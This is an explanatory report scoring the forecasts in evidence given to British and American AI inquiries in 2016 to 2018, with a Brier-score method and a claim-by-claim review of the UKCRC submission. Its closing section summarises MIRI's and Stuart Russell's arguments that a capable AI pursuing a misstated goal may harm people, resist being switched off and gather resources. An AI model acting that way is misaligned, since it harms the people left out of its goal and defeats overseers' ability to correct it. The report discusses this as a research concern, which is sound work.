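# How well the evidence given to national AI inquiries in 2016 to 2018 anticipated what followed

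## What the inquiries asked and who answered

Between 2016 and 2018, the British Parliament, the White House and the US Congress held inquiries into artificial intelligence (AI). They invited written answers from companies, academics, campaigners and the general public, called some of them to testify, and published the answers online. Many of the answers contain forecasts, such as how soon machines might match humans or how many jobs would disappear. By December 2026, enough time had passed to compare many of these forecasts with what happened.

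Old evidence of this kind is useful because nobody can revise it afterwards. Nearly all of it carries a name and a date, and much of it comes from people who would never appear in a collection of famous predictions. In this report, a *submission* is a written answer that an inquiry published, which Parliament calls "written evidence". *Oral evidence* is what invited witnesses said at a public hearing. A *contributor* is anyone who made a submission or gave oral evidence.

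### The inquiries

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began the first inquiry in March 2016. It explained in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) that it took up the subject after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its own AI policy.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the public less than four weeks that summer to respond. Two of the office's officials, Felten and Lyons (2016), released the responses in September. The National Science and Technology Council published the administration's own view, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), on 12 October, the same day the Commons committee published its report. Seven weeks later the Senate held a hearing on AI. The Office of Senator Ted Cruz, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First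 Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, described it as the first hearing in Congress devoted solely to the subject.

The largest body of evidence came from the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which published *AI in the UK* (2018). In the United States, the House Subcommittee on Information Technology held three hearings that year, on the technology, its use in government and public policy. The subcommittee's *Game Changers* (2018) is the transcript of the first, with witnesses from Intel, NVIDIA, Georgia Tech and the Allen Institute for AI. *Rise of the Machines*, by the subcommittee's chairman and its senior Democrat, Hurd and Kelly (2018), describes what they learned from the hearings. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a joint hearing in June to understand the state of the technology and the difference between narrow and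 general AI, according to its *Hearing Charter* (2018). In the autumn NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, collected comments on updating the government's AI research plan.

| Inquiry | Period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | March to October 2016 | 67 submissions, 12 witnesses |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | June to September 2016 | 161 submissions |
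| Senate hearing (Office of Senator Ted Cruz) | 30 November 2016 | 5 witnesses |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | July 2017 to April 2018 | 223 submissions, 57 witnesses in 22 sessions |
| House Subcommittee on Information Technology | February to April 2018 | 3 hearings |
| House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology | 26 June 2018 | 1 joint hearing |
| NITRD | 26 September to 26 October 2018 | 46 submissions |

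The comparison relies mostly on the British and American files because they are public, are in one language, fall within three years of each other and cover overlapping questions. France, Canada, Australia and the European Union were also debating AI at the time. Whether any of them left a file as full and as easy to attribute is an open question. The Lords did ask every contributor what Britain could learn from abroad, and they questioned the heads of the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Still, any finding about who predicted well applies only to what British and American politicians heard.

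### What they asked

Of the three big consultations, only the Lords inquiry explicitly asked for dated forecasts. In its *Call for evidence* (2017), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence first asked contributors to describe the current state of AI and what had led to it, how it was "likely to develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years", and what might speed up or slow down that development. It then asked whether the current excitement about AI was warranted. The remaining nine questions covered preparing the public, winners and losers, public understanding, which industries would benefit, data monopolies, ethics, opaque systems, the role of government and lessons from other countries.

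Counting from the summer of 2017, the five-, ten- and twenty-year forecasts fall due in 2022, 2027 and 2037. As of December 2026, the five-year forecasts came due years ago, the ten-year ones have a few months left, and the twenty-year ones are not quite halfway. The question of whether the excitement was warranted is harder to use, because "warranted" has no date or unit. But a contributor who called the excitement overblown was predicting that the following years would disappoint people, and this is often a clearer statement of what they expected than anything they wrote about 2037.

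The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave respondents a list of eleven topics but no dates. Four broad topics covered law and governance, AI for the public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. Six concerned research, such as gaps in the science, training for students, useful data sets and whether prizes might help. The last was open to anything else. A respondent could use the full length allowed without discussing the future, and American contributors who made predictions tended to do so in passing. The office's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a volume of the public responses, opens with an answer from Chris Nicholson of the software company Skymind, who wrote that driverless vehicles would affect 3.5 million American truckers but gave no year.

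The Commons committee fell somewhere between the two. It asked about the implications of robotics and AI for the "future UK workforce and job market", which witnesses could answer with a forecast, but it did not say how far ahead they should look. Its other three points covered whether Britain was exploiting the technology, how Britain funded research, and the social, legal and ethical issues.

Length limits shaped the answers too. The White House office refused to consider anything over 2,000 words, or about 180 words per topic for anyone covering all eleven. The Lords committee said on the first page of its call that responses must not exceed six sides of A4, but near the end it wrote that six pages were "strongly preferred" and that longer submissions should include a summary. Six pages allowed about half a page for each of its eleven questions, which left little room to cover the present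 state of a science, three future dates and the causes of change. Both bodies said that nobody had to answer everything, and Nicholson addressed four of the eleven topics.

The word limits probably led contributors to leave out their reasoning, since 180 words is enough to state a view about jobs but hardly enough to show where it came from. The limits also make omissions hard to interpret. If a submission doesn't mention machine-written text, for example, the contributor may have failed to foresee it or may have run out of space. This matters for *coverage*, the share of later developments that the evidence mentioned at all.

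Witnesses at the House subcommittee's hearings each had five minutes to speak, with a written statement for the record, and then took questions. Off-the-cuff answers can be very loose. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), a report on the Senate hearing, reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the research company OpenAI, put general AI "ten to a hundred years away". The near end of that range arrived on 30 November 2026 and the far end is in 2116, so almost nothing could have counted against it in the meantime. It would be unfair to treat such a remark as equal to a paragraph that someone drafted and signed.

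### Who answered

Felten and Lyons described the White House respondents as individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry, which is accurate but gives little idea of how much they varied. Nicholson's answer is a structured essay on city infrastructure, medicine and the labour market. A few pages later, another respondent's entire answer is "Use Clarke's three laws!" (presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, since Arthur C. Clarke's are about forecasting). One respondent welcomes the new overlords, and another suggests putting the questions to the AI. Someone signing as "Concerned Truck Driver" warns that AI research will automate one of the most common jobs in the country.

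The figure of 161 also overstates the number of respondents. One person's remarks fill three consecutive entries, and a student's paragraph appears twice, word for word.

The British lists are more institutional, though not uniformly. The Commons committee heard from DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory in London), Microsoft, BAE Systems, the Royal Society, the Law Society and Ordnance Survey, as well as a further education college, several people writing on their own behalf and a group called Pupils 2 Parliament. Those who wrote to the Lords included Amnesty International, the BBC, Cancer Research UK, the Children's Commissioner for England, law firms, many individual academics and the Economic Singularity Supper Club. The American research-plan exercise of 2018 was the most institutional. Only four of its 46 entries came from people writing under their own names alone, and the rest came from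 companies, professional societies, universities and policy groups.

Many contributors had something to gain. ITIF, whose Center for Data Innovation filed *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016), presented the comments as a way to help policymakers support AI and avoid "unfounded alarmist narratives" about it. This is advocacy, but it also implies a forecast, because the narratives are unfounded only if the harms they predict don't happen. A contributor's interest is a reason to consider in which direction its forecast would err, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

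One center wrote to the Lords in 2017 and to NITRD in 2018. DeepMind, Deloitte and the education researcher Rose Luckin gave evidence to both Houses of Parliament, and OpenAI took part in both the Senate hearing and the 2018 exercise. The several hundred submissions therefore represent a smaller number of independent opinions. A view put to five inquiries may have been widely held, or it may have come from a few repeat contributors.

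### Narrow AI, general AI and the state of the field

Almost everyone involved relied on a distinction between narrow and general AI. *Narrow AI* performs one kind of task and cannot transfer that ability to others. The standard example in 2016 was DeepMind's program AlphaGo. It beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that many had regarded as a grand challenge for the field. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee noted, citing DeepMind's own submission, that AlphaGo could only play Go.

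*General AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system able to do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Official definitions varied more than their writers seem to have noticed. The National Science and Technology Council required behaviour at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence required a machine intellectually indistinguishable from a human being. Hurd and Kelly required only that a system could accomplish more than one task and move between tasks by reasoning. A program that translates, writes code and plans a holiday arguably meets that last definition but falls well short of the other two, so a forecast that general AI was decades off can look right or wrong depending on which definition the forecaster had in mind. The Lords also stated that "artificial intelligence"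 in their report meant narrow AI unless they specified otherwise, so their general remarks about AI are not about AGI.

Most of the excitement at the time came from *deep learning*, a form of machine learning. In machine learning, a computer derives the rules for a task from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Deep learning does this with a neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in many layers, which is why it is called "deep". Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, gives each number a weight, and passes on a result. To train the network on examples with known answers, the computer measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Programmers then test the network on examples not used in training. In a network for recognising pictures, units in the early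 layers come to respond to edges, later ones to combinations of edges, and the last to whole objects such as a turtle.

The National Science and Technology Council cited an image recognition contest in which the best program's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, against about 5 per cent for people. It also reported two weaknesses. A trained network could have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody could extract from them a simple account of why it worked. It was also possible to build images that looked like random noise to a person but that the machine labelled confidently.

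Language was further behind. Voice assistants then on sale, such as Siri, Alexa and Cortana, could act on spoken commands. According to the same council, machine translation had become usable only in the previous few years and was far from fluent. The Commons committee wrote that translation programs struggled with syntax and did not understand what they translated, and that such understanding would require general AI. The Lords committee's box of common technical terms, from spring 2018, has five entries: algorithm, expert system, machine learning, neural network and deep learning. It has no entry for language models, the networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

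### Predictions, recommendations and conclusions

Much of what people now quote from these inquiries is a recommendation or a committee's conclusion rather than a prediction. A prediction is a contributor's claim about what will happen, and only predictions can be judged "borne out" or "not borne out". A recommendation is a contributor's view of what somebody ought to do. A committee's conclusion is what a group of politicians or officials decided after reading and hearing the evidence.

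Contributors often put a prediction and a recommendation side by side. Nicholson predicted that newer algorithms and larger data sets would make "pre-crime units" possible, and a few lines later urged governments to require transparency from any algorithm that courts or police rely on. Later events can test the prediction, but they can't test the recommendation in the same way, because a government may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Advice is even harder to assess when it rests on an unstated forecast. Someone who told Parliament in 2017 that AI needed no law of its own probably expected slow progress or modest harms, but may simply have disliked regulation, so we would be guessing if we assigned that person a prediction.

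Committee conclusions can also make expert opinion look more uniform than it was. The National Science and Technology Council reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and agreed with it. In a footnote to that sentence, the council gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away. The Lords committee wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI, citing only a submission from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Anyone who quotes either report without the evidence behind it leaves out the people who disagreed.

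A contributor's approval of a report does not show that the committee shared the contributor's view. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of very capable AI, wrote to the White House office in 2016. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, MIRI called the outcome very promising and pointed to the council's support for research on long-term capabilities. But the council also wrote, in the same passage of its report, that worries about super-intelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy".

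## How to score a prediction made in written evidence

Nobody appears to have published a scoring of the predictions in this evidence. The House of Lords held three follow-up hearings on its 2018 inquiry, the first of which covered AI's "present and predicted impact", but the purpose was to find out what had happened to the committee's main recommendations. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, also compares the committees' reports with later events. It notes that the Lords proposed a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019, and that Britain held one at Bletchley Park in 2023. This comparison helps in judging the committee's advice, but not contributors' forecasts.

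### Four steps to a verdict

One example is a forecast that the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC) gave the House of Lords in 2017. The UKCRC is a panel of computing researchers attached to Britain's professional bodies for computing and engineering. Its *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords* called it likely that "the skills required for routine knowledge-based work will decline in value".

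1. The scorer extracts the claim, separating it from any advice around it. The UKCRC's sentence goes on to predict that skills for dealing with exceptional cases will rise in value. That makes two claims, and one could come true without the other.
2. The scorer states what would count as the claim coming true. "Decline in value" could mean lower pay, fewer vacancies or fewer jobs. A reasonable test is that pay or hiring for routine office work falls relative to other work, and that AI is one of the causes.
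3. The scorer fixes a date. The UKCRC gave none for this claim, but the Lords had asked about the next 5, 10 and 20 years. An undated claim can therefore get one verdict at the five-year mark and another on the day of scoring.
4. The scorer looks up what happened and gives one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Borne out | It happened by the date, or earlier |
| Partly borne out | Part of it happened, or all of it to a lesser degree |
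| Not borne out | The date passed and it had not happened |
| Not yet due | It has not happened, but the date is still ahead |
| Too vague to score | No outcome would settle it |

The second verdict causes the most trouble when calculating a percentage. The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly forecasts, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48 per cent if partial hits count as zero and 57 per cent if they count as half. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) scored 81 old forecasts for accuracy. Of these, 66 pass if a score of one half is enough, but only 59 pass if the score must be higher. Either rule is acceptable, but a hit rate means little unless the scorer states which rule was used.

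### Accuracy and coverage

*Accuracy* is the share of a contributor's scoreable claims that came true. To measure it, the scorer checks each claim in the submission against later events. *Coverage* is the share of later developments that the contributor mentioned. The scorer measures it by listing those developments and looking for each one in the submission.

Ranking contributors by accuracy alone rewards caution. Suppose one contributor wrote only that more companies would use AI, while another made ten specific claims, of which five came true. The first would rank higher, despite having told Parliament almost nothing, even though the second gave it five useful warnings.

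Easy claims raise accuracy in the same way. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage graded the forecasts he had made for 2017. In one, he was 95 per cent confident that nobody would build human-level AI that year. He marked it true and commented, "Freebie". Submissions to Parliament also contain plenty of easy claims, which their writers seldom identify as easy.

Coverage also has a weakness, because the score depends on what the scorer puts on the list. A scorer who writes the list after reading a favourite submission will tend to include whatever that submission mentioned, so scorers should write the list before reading the submissions.

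### Putting a number on "likely"

The five verdicts ignore how confident a contributor was. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. For a single yes-or-no forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his original scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those given here.

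Brier wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by "hedging", that is, by announcing something other than what they believed. The squaring achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes the true chance is q but announces p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster announces. The term before it is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster gets the lowest expected score by announcing the probability they believe.

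Brundage could score his own forecasts this way because he had written down percentages. He gave a 70 per cent chance that an AI would reach superhuman play at the video game Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017. It didn't happen, so his penalty is 0.49. The penalty for his "freebie" forecast is 0.0025.

The UKCRC gave no percentages, so the scorer has to supply them. Suppose it called something "likely" and the thing happened. If "likely" means 60%, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it means 80%, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The scorer's guess about what the word means can therefore change the score fourfold.

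Both guesses are defensible. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, the official scale for intelligence analysts, puts "likely or probable" at about 55 to 75 per cent, which favours the lower guess. But in one of the older studies collected in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), the middle half of people's answers for "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85. The two readings of "likely" give Brier scores 0.12 apart. That gap is nearly as large as the average score of 0.146 that *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports for people who gave percentages on AI questions at the forecasting site Metaculus.

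Readers disagree more about other common words. In an online quiz taken by more than 5,000 people, "realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers, Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Readers of "possible" fall into two groups, one taking it to mean a chance near zero and the other a chance near 50 per cent, according to research reviewed by Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They also tested 19 language models, whose average reading of the word was about 51 per cent, against about 37 for people. Someone who used a language model to save time on several hundred submissions could therefore get different scores from someone who used human readings. If a "possible" event happened, the prediction would score 0.24 on the models' average reading and 0.40 on the human one.

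The five verdicts suit most written evidence better than a Brier score, which makes sense only where the contributor gave a numerical probability. Otherwise, the score would mostly reflect how the scorer converted the contributor's words into probabilities.

### The scoring date

The deadline for evidence to the Lords was 6 September 2017, so the five-year horizon ended in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT about twelve weeks later. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, from the UK Government Office for Science, dates wide public awareness of AI to that year's chatbots and image generators. The ten-year horizon runs to September 2027.

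Forecasts with this deadline are easy to misjudge. A contributor who wrote in 2017 that ordinary people would not be using AI to draft their letters within five years would have been right by twelve weeks. A reader in 2026 would probably think the forecast foolish, although it did not cover 2026.

The UKCRC's claim about routine office skills, by contrast, scores better at the later date. Only 9 per cent of British businesses used AI in 2023, according to official figures reported by Startups Magazine. AI can hardly have lowered the value of office skills across the economy by September 2022, so the verdict for 2022 is "not borne out". That share has since reached about 23 per cent. The magazine also cites a King's College London study in which firms heavily exposed to AI cut junior roles by several percentage points, even as average pay rose. This is some evidence that demand for routine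 work is falling, but not that pay is, so the verdict for December 2026 is "partly borne out".

How accurate a prediction looks can depend on when it is judged. In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". That still looked sensible when the Lords debated AI on 25 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released (*AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate*, 2022), but it is harder to defend now. In *Seven years of AI research*, Crick (2026) looks back at papers he helped to write in 2019 and finds that one paragraph can look clear-sighted and the next overtaken by events.

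The fairest practice is to score each claim at the date the contributor gave and to report any later verdict separately. A claim that something would happen "within five years" should be scored on what happened in those five years, not on whether Parliament would have been wise to rely on it for longer.

### The UKCRC's submission, claim by claim

Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, coordinated the UKCRC's response after its members were consulted. Two versions are online. The UKCRC's shorter version stops at the seventh of the Lords' eleven questions and is more cautious. The longer one adds a claim about new regulators and a remark about "the biggest disruption since the Industrial Revolution". The verdicts here are for the longer version.

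| Claim | September 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more commonplace in computers and embedded systems | Borne out | Borne out |
| Revolutionary change in some areas within 10 to 20 years, much slower change in others | Not yet due | Borne out |
| Routine knowledge work loses value | Not borne out | Partly borne out |
| Sectors that depend on "soft skills" benefit less | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
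| Transport needs new bodies to regulate driverless vehicles | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |

The first claim was very likely to come true. An embedded system is a computer inside another product, such as a car or a washing machine, and "more commonplace" requires only some increase from 2017.

The second prediction is more interesting because the UKCRC attached a period to it, which begins to run out in 2027. By December 2026 at least one area had already changed enough to count, since millions of people could ask software in plain language to write and program for them. Other areas have moved slowly, and most British businesses still report no use of AI. But the UKCRC didn't say which areas would change this much and which would move slowly. Almost any uneven pattern of progress would have fitted the prediction, so "borne out" is correct but shows little foresight.

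The claim about routine knowledge work is the best in the submission because it specifies a kind of work and a direction of change, and it could have been wrong. The American responses show that many people at the time were worried about drivers and factory workers.

The fourth claim is hard to test because of its qualifier. The UKCRC wrote that sectors relying on soft skills "that are not computationally tractable", meaning roughly that a computer can't do them in any practical way, were less likely to benefit significantly. If AI turns out to be bad at comforting patients or settling disputes, the claim is right, but if AI turns out to be good at them, a defender can reply that those skills were tractable after all and that the claim was never about them. Without the qualifier it would be a fair prediction, and early opinion leaned towards it. According to Building's *Lords report downplays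 new tech's potential to disrupt labour market*, a different Lords committee expected little disruption in physical and interpersonal sectors, though that was also a forecast, and it was about disruption rather than benefit.

The fifth claim has the strongest wording. The UKCRC wrote that transport "will most certainly need new bodies" to develop regulation for driverless cars, trucks, buses, trams and trains, and for aviation. British governments have generally preferred to give responsibility for AI to existing regulators, as Ritchie and colleagues show, but that doesn't show the claim was wrong, because a government can decline to create a body that transport needs. The claim could be scored if the UKCRC had written that Britain *would* set up new bodies by 2027. If "most certainly" is then read as a probability of 0.95, a miss would receive a heavy penalty, a Brier score of 0.90.

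Three of the five claims can be scored in 2026. Two came true and one partly did. Nothing the UKCRC said has turned out plainly false, which is a good record on accuracy.

Its coverage is weaker. The response contains nothing about software that writes text or makes pictures. It also omits three things that appear in a sketch of an ordinary day in the opening pages of the Lords committee's 2018 report: a possibly fake video of a politician, a fraudulent email in the style of the reader's partner, and a helpful bank employee who turns out to be software. The committee's footnotes link all three to technology that was already in use or that experts expected soon. In the UKCRC's defence, it wrote some months earlier and had six pages. It did raise the market dominance of large American companies and the difficulty of proving that a learning system is safe. Still, the submission would not have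 prepared a minister for most of what the public now means by AI.

### Hindsight, selection and warnings

Anyone scoring this evidence now already knows how things turned out, and that affects how they interpret words such as "likely". Suppose a contributor called two things "likely", and one happened and the other didn't. If the scorer reads the word as 0.6 both times, the average Brier score is 0.26. Reading it as 0.8 both times gives 0.34. Both are worse than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50 per cent. But a sympathetic scorer may feel that the contributor was confident about the first and only leaning towards the second. Reading the word as 0.8 for the first and 0.6 for the second gives 0.20, which makes the contributor appear to have skill that the predictions don't demonstrate.

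The same bias can affect verdicts, because a scorer can choose a generous test for a claim that nearly came true. Writing down the test before checking the outcome helps, as does asking a second person to read the claims independently. Neither fully removes the bias, because every reader in 2026 already knows about ChatGPT.

Selection is probably a bigger danger in practice, because people quote the sentences that sound best or worst. The obvious phrase to quote from the UKCRC is the vivid "the biggest disruption since the Industrial Revolution". It has neither a date nor a measure, so it would be a poor guide to how well the panel forecast anything. Reputations can still rest on such quotations. Muehlhauser (2016) studied the history of AI forecasts because he had encountered the view that the field was prone to repeated over-hype, which is hard to check from a few famous lines. Scoring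 every claim in a submission prevents selective quotation from that submission, but the submission itself may still be atypical.

Warnings need separate care because people may act on them and prevent the harm. The UKCRC saw a risk that AI would favour the privileged and leave people with poor digital skills further behind, and it recommended lifelong education in technology. If the gap had not widened, the warning might have been mistaken, or the education might have worked. The scorer should first find out whether anyone acted on the advice in time. If nobody did and the harm still didn't come, "not borne out" is fair. If someone did, the best available check is a comparison with a country that took no action. The scorer should also check the wording, since "there is a risk that" is compatible with any outcome.

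Claims that depend on policy are similarly hard to score. The UKCRC wrote that learning systems undermine existing regulation "unless we can require exhaustive testing", which predicts only what happens without such testing. If regulators do require it, the scorer should exclude the claim, so that contributors don't gain or lose marks for ministers' decisions, and report how many claims were excluded for this reason.

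## Two views of how far away general AI was

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence opened its hearings on 10 October 2017 with three professors. Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford, said that general AI was "not in sight at the moment". Nick Bostrom, who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that AI had very little common sense or true understanding of language, and that how far it would progress on these problems in the next decade was an "open question". Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, said that nobody had yet built anything that mimics what a brain can do. The committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records their exchange, and much the same disagreement recurs in the American evidence.

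Some contributors held that AI was narrow and would stay narrow for a long time. Others held that nobody could know how long, and that people should therefore start preparing. These positions partly overlap, since a person can think general AI is probably far away and still want to prepare for it.

### The case that AI would stay narrow

The committee's phrase "little to no progress" comes from Wooldridge, who wrote in his submission that there had been essentially none. At the hearing he said only that there had been no "substantial progress", and added that this was possibly provocative and the kind of thing to discuss over a pint of beer, a caveat the committee's report leaves out.

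Viscount Ridley, a member of the committee, asked Wooldridge to explain it. Ridley observed that older programs had needed an expert's knowledge written into them, while the new ones learned from scratch and in that sense could learn anything. Wooldridge replied that all the real progress of the past decade had come on closely defined tasks, such as recognising faces, for which people could supply huge numbers of examples of the task done right and done wrong.

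This is a good argument because it explains both the successes and the limits. If programs learn from labelled examples, they should do well at recognising faces, where examples are plentiful, and badly at running a small charity or calming an angry colleague, where nobody has large sets of them. Wooldridge also pointed out that AlphaGo could not explain how it played and that nobody could extract its strategy. He thought getting machines to reason about their decisions in language, as people do, might be the defining challenge for AI.

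Wooldridge also thought that nobody knew how to get from these successes to general ability. In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, an article about the hearing, he wrote that he saw "no path taking us" to the "Hollywood dream of conscious machines". He had told the peers that the lack of a known path did not make it impossible.

In 2017 researchers knew of no route to general AI. That implies general AI was far off only if one assumes that the route would still be long once somebody found it, or that researchers would see it coming well in advance. Wooldridge didn't state such an assumption, but it is a natural one for someone who had spent 25 years in a field with a long record of broken promises.

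In his evidence to the Lords, he defined general AI as machines that are self-aware and can hold a conversation like the one in the committee room, and he called this a nebulous goal. The definition combines at least two things, consciousness and conversation, which might not arrive together.

Wooldridge expected large changes from narrow AI. He told the committee that automatic speech translation had just become a commercial product, and that within a decade a phone might predict dementia or heart disease long before its owner noticed any symptoms.

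Lord Giddens, a sociologist on the committee, suspected that the obstacle might be one of logic. He brought up the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese has a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the person can give sensible replies to written questions without understanding them. Searle concluded that a computer, which also follows rules for handling symbols, doesn't understand anything either. Giddens said that mastering meaning required living in the world as an agent with a deep knowledge of human society, and he couldn't see how AI would ever do that.

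Bostrom replied that this applied better to the older programs, in which the letter A might stand for "apple" but the computer couldn't have recognised an apple. A newer program learns what an apple is from many pictures, and if it controls a robot it can connect the symbol to the movements for picking one up. This weakens Giddens's argument without refuting it, because Searle would presumably say that pictures and movements only give the computer more symbols to handle.

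The bluntest forecast in Washington came from Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. At a June 2018 hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Persons said general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Persons said the problem was extremely complex and human intelligence was hard to imitate because nobody had properly defined or understood it.

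Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who also worked for Google, spoke at the same hearing. She called AI a "nascent" science, about 60 years old, and compared it to physics before Newton. She wanted closer work with neuroscience and cognitive science so that machines would better understand the context people rely on. This suggests she thought existing methods were missing something, though she gave no date for general AI at the hearing.

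Two other researchers are harder to assign to either view. A medical emergency kept Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University away from the June hearing, but a congresswoman read out a definition from his written statement, *Testimony of Professor Jaime Carbonell* (Carbonell, 2018). It described AI as creating machines that perform "tasks normally associated with human intelligence", which a collection of narrow programs could satisfy. Oren Etzioni, who ran the non-profit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had testified to another House subcommittee in February. *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni* (Etzioni, 2018) gave its subject as the nature of AI and the role of the federal government. Neither the definition nor the topic is a forecast, so they don't show which view either man held.

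### The argument from AI winters

An "AI winter" is a period when interest in AI, and often funding, falls because researchers haven't delivered what they promised. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence described two. In the 1960s some experts said they would solve machine intelligence "within a generation". In a 1973 British review, the scientist James Lighthill doubted that general-purpose AI would come in the twentieth century, if at all.

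The 1980s boom was in expert systems, programs that follow rules taken from human specialists, for example to work out a dose of antibiotics. By one estimate, more than half of Fortune 500 companies were developing or maintaining such systems at the end of the decade. But the systems were expensive, needed constant updating, and tended to become less accurate as programmers added rules. The American defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding by a third between 1987 and 1989. Britain's Alvey Programme, which cost £350 million, failed in its main aim of making the country's computer businesses more competitive.

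Hall told the Lords that AI was in its fourth or fifth wave. Other witnesses warned that hype had damaged the field's credibility before and could do so again. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič wrote that scientists often exaggerated what AI could do in order to win research grants.

The White House's advisers made a similar argument. According to Slator, a trade publication for the translation industry, they saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and thought that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had made little headway. They also recalled that in 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40.

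The pattern is fairly persuasive. In each earlier boom, a technique worked on some problems, and people wrongly expected it to work on the rest. In 2017 deep learning was also working on some problems, and people had the same expectation of it.

Still, two winters are a small sample, and the history is not clear-cut. The committee noted that it wasn't clear whether Lighthill's review had led to any cut in research funding, and that popular accounts had exaggerated the early hype. Research also continued through the second winter. Engineers built cameras that read number plates, and researchers moved from hand-written rules towards programs that find patterns in data, which prepared the way for the later boom. Investors can lose interest while the technology keeps improving, so a forecast that the excitement would fade did not imply that AI would stay narrow.

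The committee itself thought that investment would probably last this time because companies were already using AI in real products, but that the excitement was unlikely to continue indefinitely.

### Superintelligence as a distraction

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited a different objection from the submissions of Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, and John Naughton, an academic and newspaper columnist. Both complained that public debate focused on remote threats, such as a "superintelligent" machine far cleverer than any person, and neglected more immediate ones. The committee also cited Walsh among those who blamed Hollywood and inaccurate reporting for the public's fears.

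The committee heard some evidence that attention was lopsided. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks. A minister who learned about AI mainly from such headlines might well have worried about the wrong things.

The argument that worrying about superintelligence is a distraction depends on superintelligence being remote and on the worry taking attention from present problems. The first claim needs separate support, because anyone who expected superintelligence within ten years wouldn't call it a distraction. Walsh and Naughton therefore relied on a forecast like Wooldridge's. The committee agreed with them, concluding that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane".

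### The case for preparing

MIRI, a non-profit, told the White House in 2016 that most experts expected AI eventually to surpass people in general reasoning, which was the goal of the field. It said that experts disagreed widely about how long this would take and what the systems would look like. MIRI offered no date or probability of its own.

It argued instead that people could already foresee some of the difficulties. It quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading textbook on AI, who worried about machines that are very good at pursuing a badly stated goal. If the goal leaves out some of the things people care about, the machine may push those things to extremes.

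Suppose, for example, that a program manages a factory that shares 100 units of water with a town. Each unit of goods takes one unit of water, so making *x* units leaves 100 − *x* for the town. If the program's only goal is to make *x* as large as possible, the best plan is *x* = 100, and the town gets nothing. This happens because the designers left the town out of the goal, not because the program has any malice. A cleverer program would find the same plan, only faster. Russell also argued that a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

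MIRI compared this to writing a tax code. Lawmakers choose rules they hope will produce good results, and people follow the rules in ways the lawmakers never intended. Taxpayers at least have some goodwill and common sense, which a machine may lack.

MIRI thought it prudent to start early because researchers didn't know when breakthroughs would come and there was useful work they could already do. It listed research on how to state goals correctly, make systems pursue those goals reliably, and make mistakes survivable, for instance by designing a machine with no incentive to prevent people from switching it off.

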